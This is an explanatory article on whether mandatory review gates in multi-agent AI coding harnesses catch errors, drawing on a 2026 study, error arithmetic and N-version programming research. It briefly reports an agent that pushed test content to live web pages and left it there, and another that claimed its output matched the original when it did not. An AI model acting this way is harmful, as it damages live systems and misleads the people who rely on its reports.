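# Do mandatory review gates in multi-agent code generation catch errors that a single agent would miss?

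## What is a mandatory review gate?

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software by opening and editing files, running commands and reading the output until it reports that the task is finished. The model itself only produces text. A program called the harness gives it tools, executes the commands it writes, returns the results and controls which step comes next. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are harnesses.

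Multi-agent systems run several such agents, each with its own instructions and its own conversation. In a simple division of labour, a worker writes or changes the code, and a separate agent, the reviewer, examines the result. Papers also call the reviewer a critic, verifier, judge or supervisor. A review gate is a step at which the harness holds a change until a reviewer has examined it. The gate is mandatory if the harness lets no change skip it.

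A review gate is mandatory when the harness enforces it. Telling a worker to ask for a review before it finishes does not create a gate, because the worker can finish without asking. Anthropic's Claude Code lets developers attach small programs, called hooks, to fixed points in a session, including the moment when the agent stops. A hook receives data about the event from the harness and can return a decision. A developer could start a reviewer from such a hook, so that the review would not depend on the worker remembering to ask for it. Gates sometimes fail to run, which is a separate problem.

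### One change on its way through

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes logs of agents working with and without a reviewer. One case is small enough to follow from start to finish. The worker, a model called MiniMax-M2.5, had to write a regular expression (a pattern that a program matches against text) to extract dates from log lines that contain an IP address. The task came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks with automatic graders.

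The worker wrote a pattern that found a date only when it came after the IP address, though the request didn't require that order. It tested the pattern, saw it work, saved the file and reported that it was done. In a separate run without a reviewer, the same model made the same mistake and finished after a batch of 39 tests, all of which passed. The logged examples from that batch all put the address first, so they could not have exposed the mistake. The benchmark's grader failed that run.

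In the reviewed run, the harness treated the announcement as a submission and started a reviewer, a different model called Qwen3.7-Plus. The reviewer worked in a new session, without the conversation that produced the code. It received the task, the worker's changes and access to the same machine. Its instructions were to list the task's requirements, test each one by running the actual file, and change nothing.

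The reviewer made up a log line, "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and ran the pattern on it. The pattern returned nothing. This is an executable check because its result depends on running the code, not on a model's opinion. The reviewer then returned a verdict of "not done", with seven of eight requirements met, and explained that the match had failed because the date came before the address.

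The harness passed these findings to the worker, which agreed and rewrote the pattern. The first rewrite still found nothing. After several turns of debugging, the worker wrote a version that checks for an address anywhere in the line before looking for the date, and the grader passed it.

One step of the textbook sequence is missing from this story, namely approval. In the standard design that Zhang and colleagues used, the reviewer's approval ends the run, but after an objection the harness accepts the worker's next delivery without another look. The repaired pattern was correct, and yet no reviewer had established that. (They also tried versions with up to four rounds of review, where the reviewer re-examines the revised work.)

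The catch rate is the share of wrong submissions that the reviewer rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct submissions that it rejects. A wrong submission that passes the gate is an escaped error. The repair rate is the share of rightly rejected submissions that the worker then fixes. It is separate from the catch rate because the worker may not fix an error that the reviewer catches. On another task in the same paper, a reviewer correctly showed that a worker's program did not finish cleaning up after a cancelled job, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the worker had completed a repair.

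### Four arrangements that look alike

People describe quite different set-ups as "the agent's work gets checked".

The weakest form is an instruction to verify. The developer adds a few lines to the worker's prompt telling it to run what it changed, read the real output and fix whatever is wrong, but the worker can skip these steps. Some harnesses repeat the instruction after edits during the run. This can be useful because, in the unassisted Terminal-Bench runs of Zhang and colleagues, agents ran a recognisable checking command after only 6.2 to 13.6% of editing turns, depending on the model, before the next edit or the end of the run.

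In a forced self-check, the harness reopens the task when the worker tries to stop and sends the worker back to its own code in the same conversation. Zhang and colleagues call this a "completion gate", though no reviewer is involved. In one version, the harness sends a message saying that an automated check has found the task "NOT complete", although no check has been run. It sends the same message whether the work is right or wrong, and accepts the worker's next attempt to stop.

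This crude method can work. In another run of the date task, MiniMax-M2.5 again wrote a pattern that required the address to come first, and then received that message. It ran 26 more tests without a failure, then tried a line with the date first, got no match, and traced the cause to its own assumption about the order. It fixed the pattern and passed the grader. A reviewer had found the same bug in a different run, but here the worker found it alone after the harness made it look again.

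An advisory reviewer is a second agent that examines the change but cannot block it. The worker, or a human developer, reads its findings and may go ahead regardless. A review bot that leaves comments on a pull request (a proposed change waiting to be merged into the main copy of the code) is advisory if anyone can merge the change despite them.

A blocking reviewer can veto a change, and the harness will not accept the change while the reviewer objects. In practice, somebody has to limit the number of review rounds and choose what happens when the limit is reached. The harness can discard the change, leave the decision to a human, or accept the change anyway, in which case the reviewer has only delayed it.

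A mandatory review gate guarantees that a reviewer examines every change, but it doesn't necessarily let the reviewer block one. A team could require review and still treat the findings as optional. The standard design of Zhang and colleagues falls between optional findings and a veto, since an objection sends the work back once but cannot stop it a second time. Results from that design are therefore good evidence about mandatory review with one chance to revise, and weaker evidence about review with a veto.

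### Where the reviewer came from

The role is much older than language models. In 1976 Michael Fagan described formal code inspection at IBM, in which a small team with a moderator searched a colleague's program for defects before testing began. Software companies and open-source projects later settled on a lighter practice, in which one colleague reads a change before it is merged. In 2023 two research systems assigned the roles of a software firm to language models. ChatDev had agents play executives, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, who worked through a project in conversation. MetaGPT had a product manager, an architect, engineers and a quality-assurance engineer, who handed each other documents. Typically one underlying model played all the parts, so the reviewer differed from the programmer mostly in its prompt and what it was given to read. Human inspection had relied on a second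 person with different knowledge and habits, and it was far from obvious that a different prompt would provide these. Around the same time, other researchers worked on the checking itself. Zhang and colleagues trace this work from models trained to score solutions to mathematics problems, in 2021, to critics trained to point out bugs in code, in 2024.

By 2026, AI code reviewers were ordinary commercial products. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, described a boom in AI review tools since February. The tools came from specialists such as CodeRabbit and Greptile, and from the makers of the coding harnesses Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

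A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, gives some idea of how common the practice is. LeadDev questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. These figures are better treated as rough indications, because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells review tools and benefits if people see review as the bottleneck.

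The 47% is also hard to map onto the four arrangements because it could include a worker rereading its own code in the same session as well as a separate reviewer with a veto. Most of these reviews are probably not final, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging, and 74% always or usually have a human verify what an AI review tool flags. Earlier in 2026, LeadDev reported that 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% the year before. That was a different survey with a different question, so the difference between 28% and 47% is weak evidence of growth.

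Few of these organisations can tell whether their reviewers are effective. In the survey Kerner reported, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks escaped defects, the bugs that get past review and into production.

### What a fair test requires

A weak baseline can easily bias this comparison. If an agent writes code once and stops, adding a reviewer and a round of revision will very likely improve the result, but letting the agent run its program might improve it too. The baseline should therefore be a single agent that has the same tools and can run its own tests. A good experiment also includes a forced self-check, since one found the same bug as the reviewer in the date task, and measures what the reviewer adds beyond it.

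A fair comparison must also account for the computation budget, because a second agent uses more computation and a single agent can also do more when given more. *CodeTeam* (2026) describes a multi-agent system of the same name that writes whole code repositories. Its median attempt took 44 model calls and 30.0 node-hours of machine time, compared with 14 calls and 7.0 node-hours for an older system called CodeS. Given about the same machine time as CodeTeam, a single agent passed 45.8% of the counted tests, compared with CodeTeam's 48.25%. CodeTeam's agents plan as well as verify, so the remaining difference of about two and a half points cannot be attributed to review alone. None of the systems completed a single repository in full, in 520 attempts each. Researchers who do not equalise the budget should at least count all of it, as Zhang and colleagues do by including the worker, the reviewer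 and the revisions that the reviewer triggers in their cost figures.

Correctness must be measured by something that neither agent controls. The worker's own tests are not enough, as the 39 passes on a faulty pattern show. The reviewer's approval is not enough either, because a system that submits only approved code would always score perfectly. Researchers mostly use hidden tests, which the agents never see. Hidden tests also have gaps, but the gated system and the single agent face the same ones. Zhang and colleagues also instructed their reviewers never to look for the hidden tests.

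The hidden tests should grade the finished work on every task, including those the single agent already gets right, because counting the bugs a reviewer finds would miss the damage that checking can do. In one forced self-check, a model called Kimi-K2.7-Code had set up a server that publishes web pages from a code repository. When sent back to recheck its work, it tested the server by pushing trial content to the live pages, left that content there, and failed the task. The run without a recheck passed. A single pair of runs, like this one or the one for the date task, shows that an outcome is possible but not how often it occurs, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Measuring rates requires many tasks and repeated trials.

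Even when the reviewed system clearly performs better, the reason may be unclear. In the date task, the reviewer was a separate agent, but it also had a different model, a fresh context, a prompt that encouraged more suspicion and extra time to run the code. Any of these differences might have been enough to produce the improvement. The number of agents may not be what matters. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent designs for writing review comments and refining code, and found that the single agents performed comparably and sometimes better. That comparison concerns how to build the reviewing side, not whether a gate improves a worker's code. To show that separating worker and reviewer helps, an experiment would have to keep the model, instructions and budget the same and change only which agent checks the code.

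## Why could a second agent catch more, and how much could it help?

Checking code is in some ways easier than writing it. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, the software engineer Danjou argues that the writer has to get everything right at once, while a reviewer only has to point to one thing that deserves a second look. He doesn't trust any single review agent. He runs a set of them on every pull request he opens and prompts each to attack the change from a different direction.

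Suppose a change contains three faults and a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The reviewer will notice at least one fault 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), so it would reject most such changes even though it misses most faults. But it would notice all three less than 3% of the time, and the worker has to fix all three before the change is correct. If a change has only one fault, the reviewer would reject it 30% of the time.

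Danjou's argument is weaker when the code is correct, because a reviewer that needs only one suspicion can nearly always come up with one. Danjou admits that his agents raise false alarms, which he dismisses himself. An automatic gate has nobody to dismiss them, so the worker revises code that was fine.

Another reason to expect something from a reviewer is that it isn't committed to the worker's approach. A worker tends to test its code under the same assumptions it used to write it, as happened in the date task. A reviewer that starts from the task description, in a fresh context, has not made those assumptions yet. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the everyday version of this. Someone who asks a colleague to check a long calculation hopes that the colleague will make different mistakes, and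 would have less confidence in simply repeating the calculation alone. (A worker isn't always stuck, though, as the forced self-check on the date task showed.)

Finally, a reviewer spends all of its effort on checking, whereas a worker also has to understand the task, write the code and debug it. Danjou adds that specialised reviewers have breadth he lacks, and that an agent examining a database migration notices problems he would have let through. This is a good argument for more checking, though not necessarily by a second agent. He also says he has no clean way to prove that his agents catch more than he would alone.

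### The arithmetic of one review

How much a gate could help depends on five quantities: the share of submissions that are wrong when they reach the gate (e), the catch rate (d), the false-rejection rate (f), the repair rate (r), and the chance that a needless revision breaks correct code (b). This assumes the simplest design, in which the reviewer examines each submission once, the worker revises whatever the reviewer rejects, and the harness then accepts the result.

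A wrong submission ends up correct only if the reviewer catches it and the worker repairs it, which happens with probability dr. A correct submission ends up wrong only if the reviewer rejects it and the worker breaks it while revising, which happens with probability fb. The share of wrong code after the gate is therefore

e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fb.

If 300 of 1,000 submissions are wrong (e = 0.30), a fairly good reviewer with d = 0.6 and f = 0.2 rejects 180 of them. With r = 0.5, the worker repairs 90 of those, which leaves 210 wrong. The reviewer also rejects 140 of the 700 correct submissions, and with b = 0.02, the worker breaks about three of them. So about 213 submissions are wrong at the end, or 21%, compared with 30% without the gate.

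With a weak reviewer (d = 0.15, f = 0.10, r = 0.4, and b still 0.02), the worker repairs only 18 of the 300 wrong submissions and breaks one or two correct ones. About 28% of the code is still wrong, which is a small improvement for reviewing every change.

These numbers are illustrative, but some consequences of the formula don't depend on them. The catch rate and the repair rate enter only as a product, so a better reviewer helps little if the worker cannot act on its findings. A perfect reviewer (d = 1, f = 0) would still leave 15% of the code wrong if the worker repaired half of what the reviewer rejected.

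The gate does harm when it breaks more code than it repairs, which happens when (1 − e)fb is greater than edr. In the first example, the worker would have to break correct code in more than 64% of needless revisions. With the weak reviewer, this threshold falls to 26%. It is much lower when the worker is good, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct submissions to damage. If only 5% of submissions are wrong before review, the threshold is about 3% with the weak reviewer and 8% with the better one. A gate that helps with one worker could therefore do harm with a better one, even if the reviewer stays the same.

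The formula also covers the forced self-check from the previous section. A harness that sends every submission back to the worker acts like a reviewer with d = 1 and f = 1. Its message contains no findings, so the worker will probably repair a smaller share of its errors. If the worker repairs 30% of them and b stays at 0.02, then 210 of the 300 wrong submissions stay wrong, the same number as with the fairly good reviewer. The self-check still ends with more wrong submissions, 224 instead of 213, because it sends back all 700 correct submissions, while the reviewer sends back only 140. The reviewer would repair more errors than the self-check only if dr were above 0.3.

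### What if rejected work is thrown away?

Some systems discard a rejected change and do not ask for a revision. The repair rate then doesn't matter, and neither does b. The gate passes e(1 − d) wrong submissions and (1 − e)(1 − f) correct ones, so the share of accepted code that is wrong is

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

With the fairly good reviewer, the gate accepts 120 wrong and 560 correct submissions out of 1,000. About 18% of the accepted code is wrong, lower than the 21% under the revision policy, but the gate rejects 320 submissions, 140 of them correct, and the team has to complete those tasks some other way. With the weak reviewer, 29% of the accepted code is wrong.

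This policy makes accepted code more reliable whenever d is greater than f. The difference d − f is called Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer that rejects wrong and correct code equally often has a J of 0, so its verdict gives no information about whether the code is right. If J is negative, a team would do better to accept what the reviewer rejects. J is 0.4 for the fairly good reviewer above and 0.05 for the weak one.

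J prevents a common mistake, which is to judge a reviewer by its catch rate alone. Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, reports a system of four specialised checkers that caught 76.1% of the faulty programs in a set of 99 samples. It also rejected 50% of the correct ones, so its J was only about 0.26. (The checkers were programs that analyse code without running it, not language models.)

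J alone isn't always enough to choose between reviewers. If the checkers in Rajan's system kept their rates on the 1,000 submissions above, 17% of the accepted code would be wrong, slightly less than with the fairly good reviewer, even though the checkers have a lower J. But the gate would discard 350 correct changes rather than 140. J can also be misleading when the worker gets to revise. The forced self-check rejects everything, so its J is exactly 0, yet it can improve the code.

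### When both agents struggle with the same tasks

The catch rate in these formulas is the share of the worker's own errors that the reviewer catches. A team that measures its reviewer on a general collection of bugs may get a different rate, because the worker's errors are not a random sample of bugs.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the worker fails 10% of the time and the reviewer would miss 10% of wrong submissions. On hard tasks, the worker fails 50% of the time and the reviewer would miss 70%. Averaged over all tasks, the worker fails 30% of the time and the reviewer would miss 40%. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, wrong code would pass the gate on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of tasks.

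The actual figure is 18%. The worker and reviewer both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of easy tasks and 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of hard tasks, which averages to 18%. The worker makes five-sixths of its errors on hard tasks, where the reviewer also fails most often. So the reviewer catches only 40% of the worker's errors, although it would catch 60% if they were spread evenly over the tasks. With d = 0.4 instead of 0.6, the first gate in this section would leave about 24% of the code wrong, up from 21%.

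In general, the chance that both agents fail equals the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of those rates. The covariance is a number that is positive when the tasks on which the worker fails more than usual are also the tasks on which the reviewer misses more than usual. Here it is 0.06, which is the gap between 12% and 18%. It would be zero if either agent were equally reliable on every task, and negative if the reviewer were strong where the worker is weak. Three reviewers with the same average would then give very different results:

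| Reviewer | Misses on easy tasks | Misses on hard tasks | Average miss rate | Wrong code that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak on the same tasks as the worker | 10% | 70% | 40% | 18% |
| Equally good on all tasks | 40% | 40% | 40% | 12% |
| Weak on the opposite tasks | 70% | 10% | 40% | 6% |

In the 18% case, the two agents' failures are linked because both agents do worse on hard tasks. When the worker fails, the task is more likely to be hard, so the reviewer is more likely to miss the error. The agents don't need to communicate or copy each other for this to happen. On any single task, the reviewer's chance of missing an error is the same whatever mistake the worker has made.

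### Lessons from N-version programming

N-version programming is an older kind of redundancy, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so one team's mistake should not matter. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and was used mostly in safety-critical systems because N versions cost around N times as much as one. People have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

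The hope was that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what this would require. They imagined a large population of programmers and defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion whose programs would fail on it. If a project picks two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. So even teams that never speak to each other will tend to fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated.

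Their example uses two similar coins, each with a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. Somebody picks the condition at random for both. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, but both come up tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

That difference is tiny, but it can matter a great deal when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee constructed an example in which no program fails on about 99% of inputs and at most 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion takes seventeen versions in their example, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

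They also found that more versions can make a system worse. If more than half of the programmers get a particular input wrong, a larger vote is more likely to return the wrong answer on it. The same can happen with a panel of reviewers. If three reviewers vote on the easy and hard tasks from before, each missing 10% of errors on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones, the majority misses 78% of errors on hard tasks. Wrong code then passes on almost 20% of all tasks, compared with 18% for one reviewer. If the reviewers' misses were independent, the panel would have cut this to about 11%.

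Danjou's rule, under which one objection is enough for a second look, does better here. If any of the three reviewers can reject a change, wrong code passes on 8.6% of tasks, though it would pass on only 1.9% if the reviewers' errors were independent. The rule also rejects more correct code. If each reviewer independently rejects 20% of it, the three together reject 49%.

### How often did separate programmers fail together?

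Eckhardt and Lee had little data to put into their model. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from one specification, already debugged in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million further tests and compared the results with those of a separate reference program.

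Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the observed rates would have produced about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson calculated a statistic of 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

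Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. Some programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Programmers at both universities made the common faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

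One explanation they offer is that a compiler or ordinary testing may catch the faults peculiar to one programmer, so that common misunderstandings make up a larger share of the faults left after testing. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, a reviewer that receives code after the worker has run its own tests sees a harder set of errors than the worker originally made, and perhaps the errors the reviewer is most likely to make itself.

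The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complain that some proponents of N-version programming had described their work inaccurately. They had warned in their original paper that the result may not extend to other programs and does not mean N-version programming never works. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that when the experimenters had every possible group of three versions vote, the groups were on average ten times more reliable than single versions, although some groups were still considerably worse than some single versions.

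None of these numbers apply directly to a gate, because a reviewer judges a program rather than writing a rival one. The mathematics of Eckhardt and Lee also assumes independently developed versions, which is optimistic for two agents that run on the same language model. Because the same training produced both agents, they could misread a task in the same way even if all tasks were equally difficult. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extend the models to versions whose development is not independent, including cases where the teams share some element. How much language models' errors overlap has to be measured, and a later section covers this.

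Rajan's recent argument for using several code checkers runs into the same difficulty. Rajan proves that a group of checkers provides more information than any one of them, assuming that their outputs are independent once we know whether the program has a bug. This assumption fails if some bugs are hard for every checker. Rajan measured low correlations between the checkers' scores, from 0.05 to 0.25, but acknowledges that these do not verify the assumption. More information also doesn't ensure better decisions. On a subset of 29 programs, the four checkers together judged 72.4% correctly and the correctness checker alone judged 75.9% correctly, a difference of one program.

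### Choosing a reviewer that works differently

The result changes if the two sides use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods, each with its own easy and hard inputs. A covariance then replaces the variance, as in the table above. The covariance can be negative, so in theory two versions could fail together less often than independent ones would.

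In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real N-version system. They expect the covariance to be positive in practice, but smaller than when both teams work the same way. They say it has to be measured rather than assumed.

The 2000 paper by Littlewood and colleagues is the closest match to a review gate because it applies the same mathematics to finding faults in a single program. They prove that running one procedure twice finds fewer faults than expected under independence, unless all faults are equally hard for that procedure to find. A fault that the first run missed is probably of a kind that the procedure tends to miss. Two different procedures can do better or worse than expected under independence, depending on whether the same faults are hard for both.

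They illustrate this with an experiment on railway-signalling software. Psychologists trained one group of students to check programs by reading the code and another group to check them by testing. The students worked on two programs, each with eight faults that the researchers had planted, and the analysis covered 27 readers and 36 testers. On average a reader missed 43% of the faults and a tester 48%. From the results for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs of checkers would miss:

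| Pair | Faults that both miss | If their misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

A mixed pair of one reader and one tester did best, even though readers were better than testers on average, because the two methods tended to miss different faults. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, and another by 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. The advantage of mixing was smaller in one program than in the other. In the program where faults that were hard for one method tended slightly to be hard for the other, a mixed pair still missed fewer faults (19.9%) than two readers (23.5%), so a mixed pair can be the best choice even without a negative covariance.

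The exact percentages are uncertain because they rest on sixteen planted faults and a group of students, and the pairs' results were calculated rather than observed in teams that worked together. Still, the comparison suggests how to choose a reviewer for a coding worker that has already run its own tests. Adding a reviewer that writes more tests of the same kind resembles pairing two testers, while adding one that reads the code against each requirement more closely resembles a mixed pair.

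A reviewer that differs from the worker also has to be reliable enough. Littlewood and colleagues warn in their review that a second method can be very different from the first and yet so much less reliable that using the first one twice would be better. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, the reviewer that shares the worker's weak spots misses 40% of errors on average and lets wrong code through on 18% of tasks. A reviewer that misses 50% of errors on both easy and hard tasks has a worse average but lets wrong code through on only 15% of tasks. It does better than the first reviewer as long as its miss rate stays below 60%.

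## Does adding a reviewer produce better finished code?

Zhang and colleagues, whose logs include the date task, ran the closest thing to a fair test. They compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent, with seven models as workers, and graded the finished work. Only four of the 17 use a reviewer. In the other 13, the harness gives the worker extra instructions or has it recheck its own code, so the comparison can show what a reviewer adds beyond a forced self-check.

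One model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed the work of all seven workers. Its output tokens cost less than a quarter as much as those of Qwen3.7-Max, one of the workers. The reviews were set up as in the date task, except that in two of the four designs the reviewer also read the full log of the worker's session. In two designs the reviewer based its checklist on the task alone, and in the other two it also listed the worker's claims and tried to disprove each one.

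Zhang and colleagues used a small selection of tasks from Terminal-Bench and from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real GitHub issues with hidden tests. They planned three runs of each task per worker. With no added checks, the workers succeeded on average in 55.1% of Terminal-Bench runs and 70.9% of SWE-bench runs. The table gives the average change in percentage points and the total cost as a multiple of the unchecked run.

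| What the harness adds | Designs | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to verify, at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders after edits | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| A self-check at the end, on request | 5 | +0.7 to +4.8 | 1.13 (one design) | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.20 (one design) |
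| A self-check at the end, after a false "not complete" message | 3 | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| A separate reviewer | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

On Terminal-Bench, three of the four review designs beat every self-check. On SWE-bench Verified, the best review design gained 6.6 points and the best self-check gained 6.2, so the reviewer's advantage there is mostly its lower cost. A short instruction in the worker's system prompt gained 3.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, as much as the weakest review design, for slightly less than the baseline cost.

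The study reports accuracy and cost but not the catch rate or the repair rate, so it shows only the net result of the previous section's formula. On Terminal-Bench, the best review design reduced the failure rate from 44.9% to 35.4%. That is about 21% fewer failures, after counting any that review introduced. On SWE-bench, the best design reduced failures by about 23%.

The "not complete" message is expensive because workers receive it even when their code is correct. In one version, workers took a median of 12 to 19 further steps after the message, depending on the model, and changed files in 86 to 96% of those runs. Most workers also cost more per token than the reviewer.

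The SWE-bench figures seem to slightly understate the cost of review. One review design had a total cost of 1.00 times the baseline, even though a review happens after the worker has finished its first version and so can't make that version cheaper. The reviews were probably cheap, and the workers in those runs presumably happened to spend less by about the same amount. This is plausible because agents' spending varies so much between runs. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a measurement in which token use on the same SWE-bench Verified task differed by up to 30 times.

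### How the reviewer helped, and when it came too late

In the date task, the reviewer ran an input that the worker hadn't tried. The same thing happened when Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python. The program updates account balances after transactions, and the two versions had to produce identical files. The worker tested valid and invalid transactions, and its version passed. The reviewer then tried a transaction that took a balance below zero. COBOL stored the balance in an unsigned field and dropped the minus sign, but the Python version wrote it, making the record one character too long. The worker reproduced the difference, corrected the number format and passed the grader. In the run without a reviewer, the same model reported that its files matched the COBOL output exactly, but it failed the grader.

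In the case of the cancelled jobs, the worker (GLM-5.2) noticed in its own test that the cleanup had not run, and changed the code. It believed the defect was fixed, but the reviewer correctly found that it was still there. Time ran out before the repair, so the result was no better than that of the unreviewed run, which failed the same hidden test even though the worker's own tests had all passed.

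### Do more reviews help?

Zhang and colleagues took one of the four review designs and tried it on Terminal-Bench with more reviewers, and separately with more rounds.

| Reviews | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two reviewers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four reviewers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One reviewer, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
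| One reviewer, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

When there were several reviewers, each worked without seeing the others' assessments, and a single objection sent the code back, as under Danjou's rule. The reviewers were all the same model, so they probably shared many weaknesses. Using four reviewers instead of one added only 3.1 points.

With several rounds, the reviewer received its previous checklist, retested the failed items and looked for new damage. The second round added 2.9 points, and the next two together added only 0.5. The 2.9 is an average, and the effect varied by model. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 59.5% to 70.2%, which accounts for more than half of the average gain, while Kimi-K2.7-Code fell from 60.7% to 58.3%. The reviews cost about 14 cents per run in both setups, but four reviewers cost 19% less overall than four rounds because the worker read all the objections together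 and revised its code once.

The study also used human judges. Workers built 18 visual or interactive programs, such as games and a spreadsheet, and raters from an internal company data team compared versions made with and without checks, without knowing which was which. On average, the simplest review design's win rate was 21.2 percentage points higher than its loss rate, compared with 2.7 for a self-check. Again one worker pulled the average up. Qwen3.8-Max had a margin of 82.8 points with that design, while the other six had margins between 7.6 and 12.9. All seven margins were positive, which is better evidence than the average.

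### How solid are the averages?

Zhang and colleagues used the workers' results to choose the tasks, rather than sampling at random. For Terminal-Bench, they ran a pilot on all 89 tasks with four of the workers, then chose 31 so that easy, uncertain and hard tasks were about equally common. For SWE-bench Verified, they started with 30 tasks and adjusted the set after seeing how the workers did without checks, so that it included both tasks with room for improvement and tasks the workers always solved. This is sensible for comparing designs, because a task that every run passes can't show an improvement. But it means a team can't expect the same gain on the full benchmarks or on its own work.

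There are also few tasks. Nearly all the Terminal-Bench changes are multiples of 1/84, which suggests that most workers were scored on 28 tasks with three runs each. One run would then be worth 1.2 points, and a gain of 9.5 points would be eight extra successes in 84 runs. If all runs were independent, chance would typically move the difference between two seven-worker averages by about three points. All four review designs gained more than that on both benchmarks, though the smallest SWE-bench gain was only just above it. The differences among the four designs are much less certain, since the design that gained the most on Terminal-Bench (9.5 points) gained the least on SWE-bench (3.9 points).

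A low baseline could also make every design look better than it is. On Terminal-Bench, all 17 designs beat the baseline on average, even a plain request to reread the changes, and two of the workers improved under every design. Any nudge may help those two workers, but the same pattern would appear if their unchecked runs had been unlucky. Choosing tasks on which the workers had done badly makes such bad luck more likely if the same runs also serve as the baseline, and the paper's account of its task selection doesn't make clear whether they did.

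Comparing the reviewer with the other designs is safer than comparing it with the baseline, because a low baseline inflates every design's gain. On average, review designs beat forced self-checks by about four points on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench Verified. Workers also did worse than the baseline less often with a reviewer (5 of 56 cases) than with a forced self-check (27 of 112), counting each combination of worker, design and benchmark as one case.

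Even this comparison depends partly on one worker, Kimi-K2.7-Code, whose SWE-bench score rose by 13.8 to 20.7 points with review. Without that model, the four review designs gain 1.9 to 4.8 points, while the best self-check gains 6.7 for the same six workers. Dropping a model after seeing the results isn't a fair test either, but the SWE-bench result is fragile because removing one of the seven models reverses it. The Terminal-Bench advantage is spread more evenly across the workers, so it is better evidence that the reviewer does something a self-check doesn't.

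SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real issues, whose descriptions often leave details open, but its hidden tests were written for one particular fix. A correct solution based on a different reading of the issue can fail. The issues and their fixes are also public, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training. Both problems affect unreviewed runs too, so they shouldn't create a gain from review. They can hide one, though, because when a reviewer steers the worker towards a reasonable reading of the issue, the tests may still fail the solution.

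### Would the same money buy more from one agent?

Zhang and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of letting the worker attempt the task again and keeping the better attempt. Some arithmetic gives a rough idea of how that would compare with adding a reviewer.

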